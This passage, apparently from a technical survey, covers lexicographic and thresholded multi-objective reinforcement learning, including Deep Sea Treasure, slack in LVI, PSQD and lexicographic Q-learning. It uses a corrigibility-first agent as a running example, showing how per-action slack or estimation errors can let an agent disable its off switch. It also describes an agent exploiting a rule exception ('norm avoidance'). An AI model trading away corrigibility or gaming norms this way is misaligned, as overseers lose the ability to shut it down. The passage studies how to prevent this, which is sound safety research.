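A later variant stores uncapped values and applies the cap only when choosing an action, so the action worth 20 or 0 now gets its correct value of 10. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, credits this variant to Peter Vamplew and colleagues, who published it in 2011. But the 2011 version updates each table independently, so the second table's values can depend on actions that the first filter would remove. Gábor and colleagues had already described this shortcut as an error. Dornheim observes that it seems to do little harm with small tables but badly harmed learning with a neural network. Dornheim's update therefore considers only next actions that meet the thresholds of higher-priority objectives, following a 2019 method by Li and Czarnecki for urban driving.

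### Deep Sea Treasure

The best-known success of thresholded Q-learning is on Deep Sea Treasure, a test problem that Vamplew's group introduced in 2008. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves one cell at a time, and the episode ends when it reaches one of ten treasures. The two objectives are to collect a valuable treasure and to take as few steps as possible. The nearest treasure is worth 1 and takes one step, while the richest is worth 124 and takes 19. Another is worth 24 and takes 13.

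No weighted sum selects the treasure worth 24. Suppose each unit of treasure adds $w$ to the score and each step subtracts 1. This treasure then scores $24w - 13$. It beats the nearest treasure, which scores $w - 1$, only if $w$ is above 0.52, and the richest, which scores $124w - 19$, only if $w$ is below 0.06. The same conflict rules out all eight intermediate treasures, so changing the weight only switches the agent between the nearest treasure and the richest.

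All ten treasures are nevertheless reasonable choices, because none of them is both less valuable and farther away than another. Together they form the Pareto front, the set of options where improving on one objective means losing on another. Maximizing a weighted sum misses the intermediate treasures because they lie on a concave part of the front, below the straight line between the two extremes. With a threshold of 20 on treasure value, the agent treats every treasure worth at least 20 as equally good and takes the closest, which is worth 24. With other thresholds, it takes the other treasures.

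According to Dornheim, the 2011 algorithm found the whole front in about 75,000 steps, but the designers had to know the front beforehand to place the thresholds. For example, any threshold between 24 and 50 leads the agent to the treasure worth 50, so a poorly spaced set of thresholds repeats some solutions and misses others.

Dornheim's gTLO reduces the need for this knowledge. It feeds the threshold into a neural network as an input, so a single network learns policies for many thresholds at once. During training, it draws each episode's threshold from 100 evenly spaced values. Dornheim tested it on a version of Deep Sea Treasure in which the agent sees only a picture of the screen. Over ten runs of 250,000 steps, gTLO found 98 percent of the front on average, compared with 66 percent for an earlier deep-learning version of the thresholded method and 20 percent for a weighted sum, which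 found only the two extremes. Because it shares one network across thresholds, gTLO needed about 61,000 steps to find the full front for the first time, compared with about 142,000 when Dornheim trained a separate network for each threshold.

Dornheim obtained a similar result in a simulated factory process that presses sheet steel into cups. Five times per cup, the agent sets the force that holds down the sheet, trying to make the walls even while using little material. The weighted sum again found solutions near the two ends of the front, while gTLO also covered the middle.

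Deep Sea Treasure is an easy test, however. In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) prove several of its properties and conclude that it is quite basic and not always representative of practical problems. It also suits thresholded Q-learning in particular, because the treasure reward arrives only at the end of an episode and the second objective gives the agent a reason to finish. The method can fail when either feature is missing.

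### Thresholds on rule violations

Designers have also applied thresholds to agents that must follow rules. Emery Neufeld built an agent that learns one set of Q-values for its task and another for expected rule violations, with each violation counting as −1. One version keeps every action whose violation value is above a threshold, then picks the best of these for the task. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis that builds on this work, Benoît Alcaraz considers the thresholded version more controversial than a strict order because the choice of threshold "may be somewhat arbitrary".

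Discounting makes the choice of threshold harder to interpret. Suppose the threshold is −0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A violation that is certain to occur in 70 steps has a value of −0.49, which meets the threshold, but at 60 steps its value is −0.55, which is too low. The agent may therefore accept a plan that includes the violation and reject it only later, when the violation may no longer be avoidable.

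Alcaraz's own agent uses a strict order or a margin instead of a fixed threshold. Simulated stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police, debate whether each action broke a rule, and the agent learns from their verdicts. In one test on a 10-by-10 map, the agent avoided violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without breaking a rule.

In another test, where waiting without a passenger was not penalized, the agent waited until evening before picking up its passenger, because an exception for late taxis then allowed it to drive fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The agent had broken no rule, so its violation value was already perfect, and neither a higher threshold nor a stricter ranking would have changed its behavior.

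### Why the Bellman equation fails

Ordinary Q-learning doesn't need to track past rewards because rewards add up. If an agent has already earned 8 points, those points are part of the total whatever it does next, so they don't affect which action is best. With a threshold of 10, however, an agent with 8 points needs only 2 more, so an action worth 3 is as good as one worth 12. For an agent with no points, only the action worth 12 reaches the threshold. The best action can therefore depend on what the agent has already collected, but a Q-table indexed only by state stores the same values for both agents.

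Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a driver crossing a country on toll roads. An employer pays the tolls up to a fixed budget, so the driver has no reason to save money within it and wants the most enjoyable destination. Suppose the budget is $100, and the driver reaches a city from which a seaside town costs $50 more and a dull town costs $10. A driver who has already spent $30 should go to the seaside, but one who has spent $80 should go to the dull town, because the seaside would bring the total to $130. Thresholded Q-learning compares only the future cost with the budget. Since $50 is less than $100, it sends both drivers to the seaside.

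Vamplew and colleagues found in 2011 that the method fails in this way when the thresholded objective gives rewards before the end of an episode. Tercan and Prabhu report that a weighted sum does better in such cases. Deep Sea Treasure avoids the problem because the submarine collects treasure only on its last move.

The threshold causes the difficulty, not the ranking of objectives. When objectives are strictly ranked, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state. Shakerinava and colleagues contrast this with constrained problems, where the agent must keep an objective within a limit.

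One remedy is to include the past in the state. In the toll example, the agent would treat "junction with 70 dollars left" and "junction with 20 dollars left" as different states. Tercan and Prabhu prove that a single reward on these larger states ranks journeys exactly as the original thresholded problem does, so the convergence proofs for ordinary algorithms apply again. However, this increases the number of states. With several thresholds, the designer also has to find out which ones the agent can meet together, and it is hard to tell an impossible combination from one the agent is slowly learning to meet.

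### Thresholds on averages

Including past rewards helps when the threshold applies to each run separately, as a travel budget does, but may not help when it applies to an average over many runs. A requirement that an off switch keep working with probability 0.95 applies to an average, because a single run shows only whether the switch worked that time.

*An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a small problem called Space Traders. A ship flies to another planet and back, choosing between three routes on each leg. The agent must have at least an 88 percent chance of completing the round trip and, subject to that, take as little time as possible. The best policy is to fly out by the direct route, which succeeds 90 percent of the time, and return by a slower, safer one.

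The agent had access to its accumulated reward but found this policy in only one of 20 runs. The success reward arrives only at the end of the trip, so the agent has collected zero when it reaches the far planet, whichever way it came. From there, the direct route home meets the 0.88 threshold on its own, and the agent chooses it because it is faster. But taking direct routes on both legs would bring the overall probability of success below 0.88, so the agent has to fly out by the safe route. The resulting policy meets the threshold but takes longer than necessary. To choose correctly at the far planet, the agent would have to account for trips that failed before reaching it, but its values there don't reflect those failures.

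More accurate estimates did not solve the problem. When Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, which suppresses noise, all 20 runs settled on the same suboptimal policy. They then added a penalty of −1 for each failed trip, and all 20 runs found the best policy. But when they inserted one more state between the choice of the direct route and the possible failure, the agent went back to the suboptimal policy.

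Noise causes a separate problem near the threshold. Ding and colleagues point out that with a single reward, or a weighted sum, an estimation error can lower the agent's return only by about the size of the error. But with a threshold, a small error can make an unsatisfactory action look satisfactory, and the loss can be arbitrarily large. With a fixed learning rate, some of their runs ended with policies that missed the 0.88 threshold.

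How much an estimation error matters depends on what the threshold represents. Suppose the threshold on corrigibility is 0.95, and an error of 0.02 makes an action with a true value of 0.94 look like 0.96. An agent that takes this action falls only 0.01 short of the requirement. This is serious if something changes abruptly at 0.95, as in an example by Ding and colleagues where any shortfall carries a 100-point penalty. If the designer picked 0.95 as a round number, a single error does little harm, although repeated errors could add up over a long run. An error in the other direction makes the agent reject a satisfactory action and lose what it would have gained on the lower-priority objectives.

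### A maze that no threshold solves

Tercan and Prabhu found another failure that occurs even when the first objective gives no reward until the end of the episode. In their example, a small maze, the goal is two steps from the start, with a penalty tile in between. A detour around the tile takes four steps. The first objective is to reach the goal, and the second is to avoid penalty tiles. The obvious solution is the detour, which reaches the goal without a penalty.

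Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The table lists the first objective's values for two actions at the start and two in the cell beside the goal, where the detour ends. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is.

| Action | No discounting | Discounted | Discounted, capped at 7 during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: step onto the penalty tile | 10 | 9 | 6.3 |
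| Start: begin the detour | 10 | 7.29 | 5.1 |
| Beside the goal: enter it | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Beside the goal: walk into the wall | 10 | 9 | 6.3 |

With discounting and a threshold of 10, only the action that enters the goal meets the threshold. Everywhere else the agent still tries to increase its first objective, so at the start it chooses the route over the penalty tile, which is worth 9, instead of the route worth 7.29. The second objective can only break ties between equally short routes.

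Without discounting, every action has a value of 10 and meets the threshold. Even walking into the wall does, because a Q-value measures the return from taking an action and then acting optimally for that objective, and the agent could still enter the goal on the next step. The choice of action therefore depends on the second objective. Since staying put incurs no penalty, the agent has no reason to enter the goal. It can remain beside the goal forever, because the values stay at 10 however long it waits.

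A lower threshold with discounting doesn't help. If the agent learns uncapped values, three things can happen:

- Above 8.1, the agent still walks over the penalty tile.
- Between 7.29 and 8.1, the detour fails the threshold, but walking into the wall at the start passes with a value of 8.1. The agent prefers this to the penalty tile and never leaves.
- At 7.29 or below, the detour passes, but so does walking into the wall beside the goal, and the agent need not arrive.

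In general, the threshold would have to be at most $\gamma^3 R$ to allow the detour, where $R$ is the goal reward, and above $\gamma R$ to rule out walking into the wall beside the goal. These conditions cannot both hold when $\gamma$ is below 1. The 1998 update instead fails because it caps the value of entering the goal at the threshold and then discounts it, so every earlier action falls below the threshold. With a threshold of 7, as in the last column, the agent compares 6.3 with 5.1 at the start and again walks over the penalty tile.

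Tercan and Prabhu classify objectives by three properties to explain when the method works. An objective is constrained if it has a threshold. An endpoint objective gives reward only in the final state, while a path objective also gives reward along the way. A terminating objective gives the agent a reason to end the episode. Thresholded Q-learning works on Deep Sea Treasure, where the constrained objective is an endpoint objective and the unconstrained one, saving time, is terminating. It fails in the maze because avoiding penalties gives the agent no reason to finish. It also fails when the constrained objective is a path objective, as in the toll example.

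These successes do not guarantee that the method works on every problem of the same type. Tercan and Prabhu tested it on a task with the same favorable combination as Deep Sea Treasure but with six objectives. The agent had to search a branching tree for a fruit with the right mix of nutrients, and it failed to find the right fruit.

A second maze shows that a single threshold can fail even with a terminating objective. Four rows of penalty tiles lie between the start and the goal. The first and last rows carry a penalty of 5 and the two middle rows a penalty of 4, and avoiding each row takes two extra steps. A designer might reasonably want the agent to avoid the high-penalty rows and cross the low-penalty ones. With the same numbers as before, the threshold must be at most 3.14 to allow a detour around the first row. But values rise as the agent gets closer to the goal, and a detour around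 the next row is worth 3.87. A threshold low enough for the first detour therefore allows all the later ones, and the agent avoids the low-penalty rows too. To get the intended policy, the designer would need different thresholds in different parts of the maze.

Tercan and Prabhu tried to repair the algorithm by changing how it updates its values. The original update fails because it assumes that the agent will act optimally later, so they first used the action that the agent actually takes next. The policy then oscillated constantly. Another version assumed that the agent would choose the best action for the second objective from those satisfactory for the first. This prevents the agent from relying on a step into the goal that it never takes, but the values can become unstable.

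Suppose the threshold is 8 and the agent is beside the goal. While it plans to enter, walking into the wall is worth 9, which is satisfactory. The update may then be calculated as if the agent will keep walking into the wall, so the estimated value of doing so falls below 8. Entering the goal is now the only satisfactory action, the estimate rises back towards 9, and the cycle repeats. A buffer around the threshold can stop the policy from changing, but the final policy then depends on the agent's initial estimates. For the general problem, Tercan and Prabhu turned to policy gradients, which do not require optimal Q-values.

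## Slack: giving up a set amount of a higher objective

Unlike a threshold, slack lets a designer accept a trip up to 20 percent longer than the fastest without knowing in advance how long the fastest will take. Dividing the slack among individual actions is harder, because designers usually care about the total loss over a whole run, but an agent that filters actions needs a limit on the loss each time it acts.

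### Lexicographic value iteration

The best-known planning algorithm with slack is lexicographic value iteration (LVI), which Wray and colleagues introduced in the 2015 paper on cars and tired drivers. As a planning algorithm, it needs the transition probabilities and rewards in advance. It extends ordinary value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state until the values stop changing.

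LVI first runs value iteration on the top objective alone, with every action available. In each state it then keeps the actions whose Q-value is within a margin $\eta_1$ of the best:

$$A_2(s) = \left\{a \in A_1(s) \;:\; \max_{a' \in A_1(s)} Q_1(s,a') - Q_1(s,a) \le \eta_1\right\}$$

Here $A_1(s)$ contains all the actions available in state $s$. Next, LVI runs value iteration on the second objective using only the actions in $A_2$, keeps those within $\eta_2$ of the best, and repeats this for each remaining objective. If every margin is zero, LVI follows the strict order.

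The Q-values for the first objective are calculated as if the agent will act optimally for that objective from the next step on. The final policy often doesn't, because it uses lower objectives to choose among the actions that remain. The agent can give up $\eta_1$ now, another $\eta_1$ at the next step, and so on, so its total loss can be much larger than $\eta_1$.

### From a total allowance to an allowance per action

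The largest possible total follows from a geometric series. Let $V_1$ be the best achievable value on the first objective and $V_1^{\pi}$ the value of the final policy. The first action loses at most $\eta$. The second also loses at most $\eta$, but discounting reduces this to $\gamma\eta$, the third loses at most $\gamma^2\eta$, and so on:

$$V_1(s) - V_1^{\pi}(s) \;\le\; \eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

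The designer can therefore keep the total loss within $\delta$ by setting $\eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a total allowance of 1 allows a margin of 0.01 per action, and a margin of 0.05 per action can lead to a total loss of 5.

An agent can lose 5 even in a problem with one state and two actions, where one action gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0.95. The best total is 100. Taking the worse action once and the better one forever after gives 99.95, so the worse action passes a filter with a margin of 0.05. If the worse action scores higher on the second objective, the agent takes it at every step and ends up with a total of 95.

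The allowance per action shrinks as the agent looks further ahead. At a discount factor of 0.999, a total slack of 1 allows only 0.001 per action, and without discounting the allowance is zero.

### Convergence and a test on real roads

Once the values for the higher objectives have settled, each round of LVI's updates shrinks the distance between any two sets of value estimates for the next objective to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value, so the estimates converge to a single answer. Convergence is harder to prove when the ranking of objectives differs between states. LVI then groups the states by ranking and updates one group at a time while holding the values of the others fixed, so an update to one group can disturb values that had already settled in another.

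Wray and colleagues prove that the whole procedure converges if the group with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed. They expect this in some problems with a goal state, where the values in other groups depend on those in the group containing the goal. If all states share one ranking, as they would for an agent that puts corrigibility first in every state, there is only one group and the assumption holds.

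Experiments with LVI used road maps of ten American cities. At each intersection the planner chose a road and, where the speed limit was at least 30 miles per hour, whether the car should drive itself. An attentive driver became tired with probability 0.1 at each step. The first cost was travel time, and the second was time that a tired driver spent driving manually. Travel time ranked first when the driver was attentive, with a slack of 10 seconds, and the second cost ranked first when the driver was tired. On a map of streets north of Boston Common, the policy took a direct route when the driver was attentive and a longer route with self-driving when the driver was tired.

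LVI took somewhat longer than value iteration on a weighted sum. For New York, with 3,608 states, LVI took about 4.5 hours and value iteration about 4, while a version of LVI on a graphics processor took under nine minutes. The experiment showed that LVI can produce sensible routes in a reasonable time, but it did not compare them with the best routes that a 10-second slack would permit. With a discount factor of 0.99, the safe rule would reduce the 10-second slack to 0.1 seconds per intersection, which would rarely be enough to justify a different road.

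### Too tight or too loose

The safe rule is usually too strict because it is calculated as if the agent gave up its full allowance at every step forever. In the earlier example, actions A, B and C have corrigibility values of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.50 and task values of 0, 5 and 100. If the agent makes this choice only once, B loses 0.01 of corrigibility, which is acceptable to a designer who allows a total loss of 0.02. But at a discount factor of 0.99, the rule allows a loss of only 0.0002 per action, so the agent takes A and would do so even if B's task value were a million.

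Wray and colleagues note that designers can relax the rule in practice. With a margin of 0.02 per action, the agent takes B. But the bound on the total loss is then 2, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot fall by more than 1. The actual loss can also be large. Suppose the agent faces the same choice 100 times, and each time B carries an independent 1 percent chance of disabling the off switch. B passes the filter every time, but if the agent always takes it, the probability that the switch still works after all 100 choices is about 0.37.

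Slack per action also fails in the small maze that Tercan and Prabhu used to argue against thresholds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the short route over the penalty tile is worth 9 and the detour 7.29, so the margin must be at least 1.71 to allow the detour. Beside the goal, walking into the wall is worth only 1 less than entering the goal, so a margin of 1 already allows the agent to wait there forever and receive 0 instead of 10, which is the loss the formula gives for that margin. If the designer treats 1.71 as the total allowance, the safe margin is 0.171, which is too small to allow the detour, and the agent crosses the penalty tile.

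### A sequence of constrained problems

Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*, removed the limit on slack per action and kept only the limit on total slack. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, a later paper by Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, sets out this method for problems where the agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost.

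The planner first finds the lowest possible expected value of the first cost, $V_1^{*}$. It then minimizes the second cost among policies whose expected first cost is at most $V_1^{*} + \delta_1$. The minimum, $V_2^{*}$, sets a similar limit for the third stage, and so on. Each stage after the first is a constrained problem, in which the planner minimizes one cost while keeping the earlier costs within their limits.

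A linear program can solve each stage. Its unknowns are the numbers $x(s,a)$, the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. At stage $i$, the program solves

$$\min_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,C_i(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,C_j(s,a) \le V_j^{*} + \delta_j \;\text{ for all } j < i$$

where $C_i(s,a)$ is the cost of an action on objective $i$. Further constraints ensure that the agent leaves each state as often as it enters it, apart from the start and the goal. The probability of taking $a$ in $s$ is then $x(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $x$ over all actions in $s$.

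The same approach solves the maze. With a total slack of 1.71 from the start, the agent takes the detour, because it avoids the penalty and its value of 7.29 is exactly the minimum allowed. Waiting once on the way would reduce the value below that minimum.

According to Miura and colleagues, Pineda's group found that LVI's policy can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. LVI also considers only deterministic policies, but the best policy may be a randomized one. In one example, an agent chooses between road A, with a cost of 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and road B, with costs of 1 and 0. With a slack of 0.3 on the first cost, the best policy takes road B with probability 0.3, which lowers the expected second cost to 0.7. A deterministic policy can stay within the slack only by always taking road A, which has a second cost of 1. Finding the best deterministic policy is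 NP-hard in general.

A safety-minded designer may not want the agent to randomize. With a total slack of 0.02 on corrigibility, the best policy in the example with A, B and C takes B about 98 percent of the time and C about 2 percent. This raises the expected task value from 5 to about 6.9, but C has an even chance of losing the off switch. A margin of 0.02 per action would exclude C entirely. The total slack also limits only the expected loss from the starting state, so the agent can lose much more than 0.02 in a situation that rarely arises. The safe version of LVI bounds the loss from every state.

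Miura and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations, setting LVI's slack per action equal to the other method's slack for the whole run. In a search-and-rescue problem, small changes in LVI's slack caused sudden jumps in rescue time and fuel use, while the optimal policies shifted gradually. In a car-racing problem, the two methods reached similar values on two of the three tracks, though LVI's fluctuated more. On the third track, LVI failed to give up time for the lower objectives, but its scores on those objectives were not significantly different from the other method's. The measured differences were much smaller than the worst case.

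More slack can also hurt an objective further down the list. Allowing a larger loss on the first objective can let the second reach a better value, which tightens the constraint when optimizing the third. Miura and colleagues give this as a reason values can fluctuate as slack increases.

The constrained method can require a lot of computation because the linear program covers every state. Miura and colleagues reduced the computation with heuristic search, which adds states only when a promising route reaches them. On the larger search-and-rescue problems, with tens of millions of states, the full linear program solved none of the test cases within an hour. Heuristic search solved most of them after examining a few thousand states. On one racetrack, heuristic search had to examine more than half the states and was often no faster than the full linear program.

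Miura and colleagues also prove that their version of slack cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable. If some policy reaches the goal with certainty, and failing to reach it makes the first cost infinite, then there is an optimal policy that reaches the goal. Travel time is such a cost, because an agent that never arrives takes infinite time. But in a constrained problem with fixed limits, the designer can set a limit that no policy meets.

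### Slack in a driving agent

These planning methods need a model of the environment, which a learning agent lacks. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) adapted slack for a simulated car that learns from experience. Separate neural networks estimate the Q-values for different aspects of driving, such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic rules.

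Li and Czarnecki started from the thresholded algorithm of Gábor and colleagues but found that its capped updates were too sensitive to errors. Suppose a collision counts as −1, the threshold is −0.5 and the discount factor is 0.99. In a safe state, an error of just over 0.005 in the network's estimate for the next state can push the updated value below the threshold. They therefore had the networks learn uncapped values and measured the margin from the best current estimate. They describe the result as essentially a Q-learning version of LVI, and the same bound of $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ applies to the total loss.

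The bound assumes correct Q-values. If each estimate can be off by up to $e$, an action that appears to be within the margin $\eta$ of the best may be as much as $\eta + 2e$ below it. With $\eta = 0.01$, $e = 0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on total loss rises from 1 to 3. Skalse and colleagues' Q-learning method filters actions in a similar way but uses very small margins, so Tercan and Prabhu classify it as a method for strict order.

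The filter also makes exploration safer. When the car explores to learn about traffic rules, it picks a random action from those that the higher-ranked objectives allow. In principle, it can practice at intersections without trying maneuvers that it already predicts will cause a crash, though its collision estimates are poor early in training. A designer can also replace any of the networks with hand-written rules, because the objectives interact only through the set of actions that each one passes on.

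Li and Czarnecki trained the car on multilane roads and intersections, where it learned to yield and change lanes. It then drove on a ring road without further training or loss of performance. To speed up learning, they trained additional networks on the car's interaction with one surrounding vehicle at a time and used these networks' estimates as inputs to the main network.

### Continuous actions

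An agent controlling a robot arm can't check every action against the margin if the arm can apply any combination of forces to its joints. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) extended slack to such problems. Its method, PSQD, builds on soft Q-learning, in which the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. The agent is also rewarded for varying its actions, so it learns many nearly optimal actions for each objective and has more to choose from when pursuing lower objectives.

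For each higher objective $i$, let $c_i(s,a)$ be 1 if the action is within $\varepsilon_i$ of the best and 0 otherwise. The combined Q-value for $n$ objectives is

$$Q_{\succ}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \ln c_i(s,a) + Q_n(s,a)$$

Since $\ln 1 = 0$, an action that every higher objective allows keeps its value on the last objective. Any other action gets a value of minus infinity and so a probability of zero. With a margin of 0.02 on corrigibility, an agent choosing among A, B and C would take B with probability about 0.993 and A with probability about 0.007. It would never take C, however high its task value.

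Rietz and colleagues describe this as turning a lexicographic problem into one with a single reward. That reward includes infinite penalties and depends on Q-values that the agent must first learn in its environment, so a designer could not write it down in advance. Their description is therefore consistent with the result that no ordinary reward can express strict priority in every environment.

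With a finite set of actions, PSQD's updates for the lowest objective provably converge to the optimal soft Q-values among the allowed actions. The proof doesn't cover continuous actions, for which the agent relies on neural networks and random sampling. It draws candidate actions from the policies it has already learned, rejects those outside the margins and weights the rest by their value on the current objective. The margin applies to each action separately, so losses on a higher objective can add up over a run.

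PSQD can reuse skills learned separately. Rietz and colleagues trained one agent to avoid an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U and another to reach the top of the map. Combining their Q-values without further training produced an agent that never hit the obstacle. However, it sometimes became trapped inside the U, because its navigation values had been learned without the restriction and still led straight through the obstacle. They then retrained the navigation values on the data already collected, after discarding every move that the obstacle objective forbade. The agent learned to drive out of the U and around it, and did about as well as a standard path planner.

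Learning the objectives in order of priority also prevents conflicts that training them separately would cause. If one objective rewards moving left and the next rewards moving right, their separately learned sets of good actions may not overlap, leaving no actions to choose from for a third objective. PSQD avoids this by relearning the second objective using only actions that the first allows.

In the navigation comparison, only PSQD avoided all collisions while learning the second objective. The alternatives included a version that replaced the strict filter with a penalty for violations. Some alternatives reached the goal faster by driving through the obstacle. In another test, a simulated robot arm with nine action dimensions had to reach a target without entering a forbidden region. PSQD moved the arm around the region, while an agent that added the two sets of Q-values moved it through.

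The margins are difficult to choose because they are in the units of each objective's Q-values. Rietz and colleagues point out that lexicographic tasks don't depend on the relative scale of rewards, so enlarging the navigation reward cannot make a collision worthwhile. But multiplying the collision penalty by 10 makes the differences between collision values roughly 10 times larger, and the same $\varepsilon$ then forbids many more actions. Discounting and errors in the network's estimates also affect the scale. Rietz and colleagues suggest examining the Q-values in a few important states and choosing a margin that excludes the unwanted actions there, though that margin may not suit other states.

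### Other rankings and costs

A single ranked list is too simple for some problems. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) arranges objectives in a graph with no cycles and assigns a separate slack to each link. For example, a car could accept a 10-second delay to reduce the driver's fatigue but no delay to improve the passengers' view, without ranking fatigue against the view.

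Wray and colleagues let the ranking vary between states but kept the reward functions the same everywhere. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025) lets both depend on context and tests the approach in simulation and on a mobile robot. Policies made for different rankings can conflict when combined. If the policy for one room sends a robot to the next room, and the policy there sends it back, the robot can go back and forth forever even though each policy works on its own.

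Some costs should be measured by their worst single step instead of their sum. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) combines costs of this kind with summed costs. Suppose one route has ten steps with a danger of 1 each, and another has a single step with a danger of 8. The second route has the lower sum but the higher maximum. A planner that minimizes the maximum must keep track of the worst step so far, because after a danger of 8, further steps of up to 8 don't raise the maximum. The toll-road driver similarly had to remember how much of the budget was left.

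Designers must also decide which objective the slack applies to. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein used lexicographic preferences with slack to reduce the harmful side effects of agents whose models of the world are incomplete. The agent learns a penalty for side effects from feedback. Its assigned task ranks first, and the slack is how much task performance it may give up to avoid side effects. The approach reduced side effects in tests on three problems. In a corrigibility-first agent, the slack would instead be how much corrigibility the agent may give up for lower-ranked objectives.

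## Convergence of lexicographic Q-learning and its tolerance for ties

Lexicographic Q-learning, the value-based algorithm of Skalse and colleagues, handles ties by treating estimates within a small tolerance of each other as equal. It provably converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the tolerance is small enough, but the required tolerance depends on the value gap, which the agent doesn't know when it starts learning.

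### The algorithm

The agent keeps one table of Q-values per objective. In state $s$ it starts with the set of all actions, $\Delta_0(s)$, and filters them one objective at a time:

$$\Delta_i(s) = \left\{a \in \Delta_{i-1}(s) \;:\; Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in \Delta_{i-1}(s)} Q_i(s,a') - \tau\right\}$$

Here $\tau$ is the tolerance. The agent usually picks at random from the actions that survive the last filter, but occasionally explores by picking from all actions. The probability of exploring must fall to zero, but slowly enough that the agent keeps trying every action. Setting it to one over the number of visits to the state meets both conditions.

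After each step, the agent updates every table from the same experience:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_{i-1}(s')} Q_i(s',a')\Big)$$

Lexicographic Q-learning differs from ordinary Q-learning only in taking the maximum over the actions that the higher objectives allow. Suppose the next state offers the four actions from the earlier examples, with corrigibility and task values of (1.00, 0) for A, (0.99, 5) for B, (0.50, 100) for C and (1.00, 3) for D. With a tolerance of 0.005, only A and D pass the corrigibility filter, so the task update uses D's value of 3. An unrestricted update would use C's value of 100, although the agent will never take C.

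Skalse and colleagues also allow the SARSA update, which uses the value of the action the agent takes next, and the Expected SARSA update, which uses the average value over the actions it might take. They describe the 1998 algorithm of Gábor and colleagues as the special case with a tolerance of zero.

### Five conditions for convergence

Theorem 1 guarantees that the agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

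- There are finitely many states and actions.
- All rewards are bounded.
- Either every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the episode with probability 1.
- For every action in every state, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.
- The tolerance is above zero and below the smallest difference between the Q-values of two actions in the same state, on any objective.

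Most of these are standard conditions for ordinary Q-learning. The fourth ensures that the agent keeps learning but that noise averages out. A learning rate of $1/n$ on the $n$th update satisfies it. With a rate of $1/n^2$, the rates add up to only about 1.64, so the estimates can stop moving before they reach the right values. With a constant rate, the noise never averages out. If a one-step reward has noise with a standard deviation of 1, a constant rate of 0.1 leaves the estimate fluctuating forever with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The estimates for two tied actions would then be within 0.005 of each other only about 1 percent of the time.

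The convergence proof for lexicographic Q-learning is by induction on the objectives. The update for the top objective does not depend on the others, so it is ordinary Q-learning, and its estimates converge to the true values. Eventually the errors become and stay small enough that the first filter keeps exactly the best actions in every state. From then on, the second objective's update is also ordinary Q-learning, in a smaller problem that contains only those actions. Its earlier estimates do not affect the limit, because Q-learning converges from any starting estimates. Once the second objective's estimates are accurate enough, the same argument applies to the third, and so on. The agent does not need to detect which stage it has reached, because it updates all the tables throughout.

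Theorem 2 extends the result to a version based on double Q-learning, which corrects a bias that ties make worse. The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If ten actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.54. A state with many equally good actions therefore looks better than a state with only one such action. Double Q-learning keeps two tables per objective and updates one of them, chosen at random, after each step. One table picks the best next action and the other supplies its value, so the error that makes an action look best doesn't also inflate its value. The filter uses the average of the two tables.

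Both theorems are about tables. Skalse and colleagues also combine the algorithm with neural networks, but the theorems don't cover that version.

### How small the tolerance must be

In the published paper, the fifth condition reads

$$0 < \tau < \min_{i,\,s,\,a \ne a'} \left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a')\right|$$

where $q_i$ is the true Q-value. Taken literally, this excludes exact ties. If two actions tie on any objective in any state, the minimum is zero and no tolerance qualifies. If no actions tie, the top objective alone determines the choice in every state, and the lower objectives never matter. The condition makes sense only if the minimum covers nonzero differences, which is the value gap.

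Even with this correction, the condition is stricter than necessary, because the filter compares each action only with the best one. If three actions are worth 1.00, 0.500 and 0.499, the smallest difference between them is 0.001, but a filter with a tolerance of 0.1 still keeps only the best action.

The condition describes the limit, when the estimates are exact. Before then, the tolerance also has to be large enough to absorb errors. Suppose every estimate is within $e$ of its true value, and let $g$ be the gap between the best actions and the next best. Two tied actions can appear to differ by $2e$, and an action that is worse by $g$ can appear to be worse by only $g - 2e$. The filter is certain to be right if

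$$2e \le \tau < g - 2e$$

This is possible only when the errors are below a quarter of the gap, and a tolerance of half the gap allows the largest errors. For A, B and D, where the gap on corrigibility is 0.01, the errors must be below 0.0025 and the best tolerance is 0.005.

Rare disasters make the gap very small. Suppose one action has a one-in-a-million chance of disabling the off switch and another has none. The errors must be below 0.00000025, and the agent would need to try the risky action about 16 million times for the standard error of its estimate to fall that far. Until an accident happens, the two actions look exactly equal, so the agent chooses between them by their task values at any tolerance.

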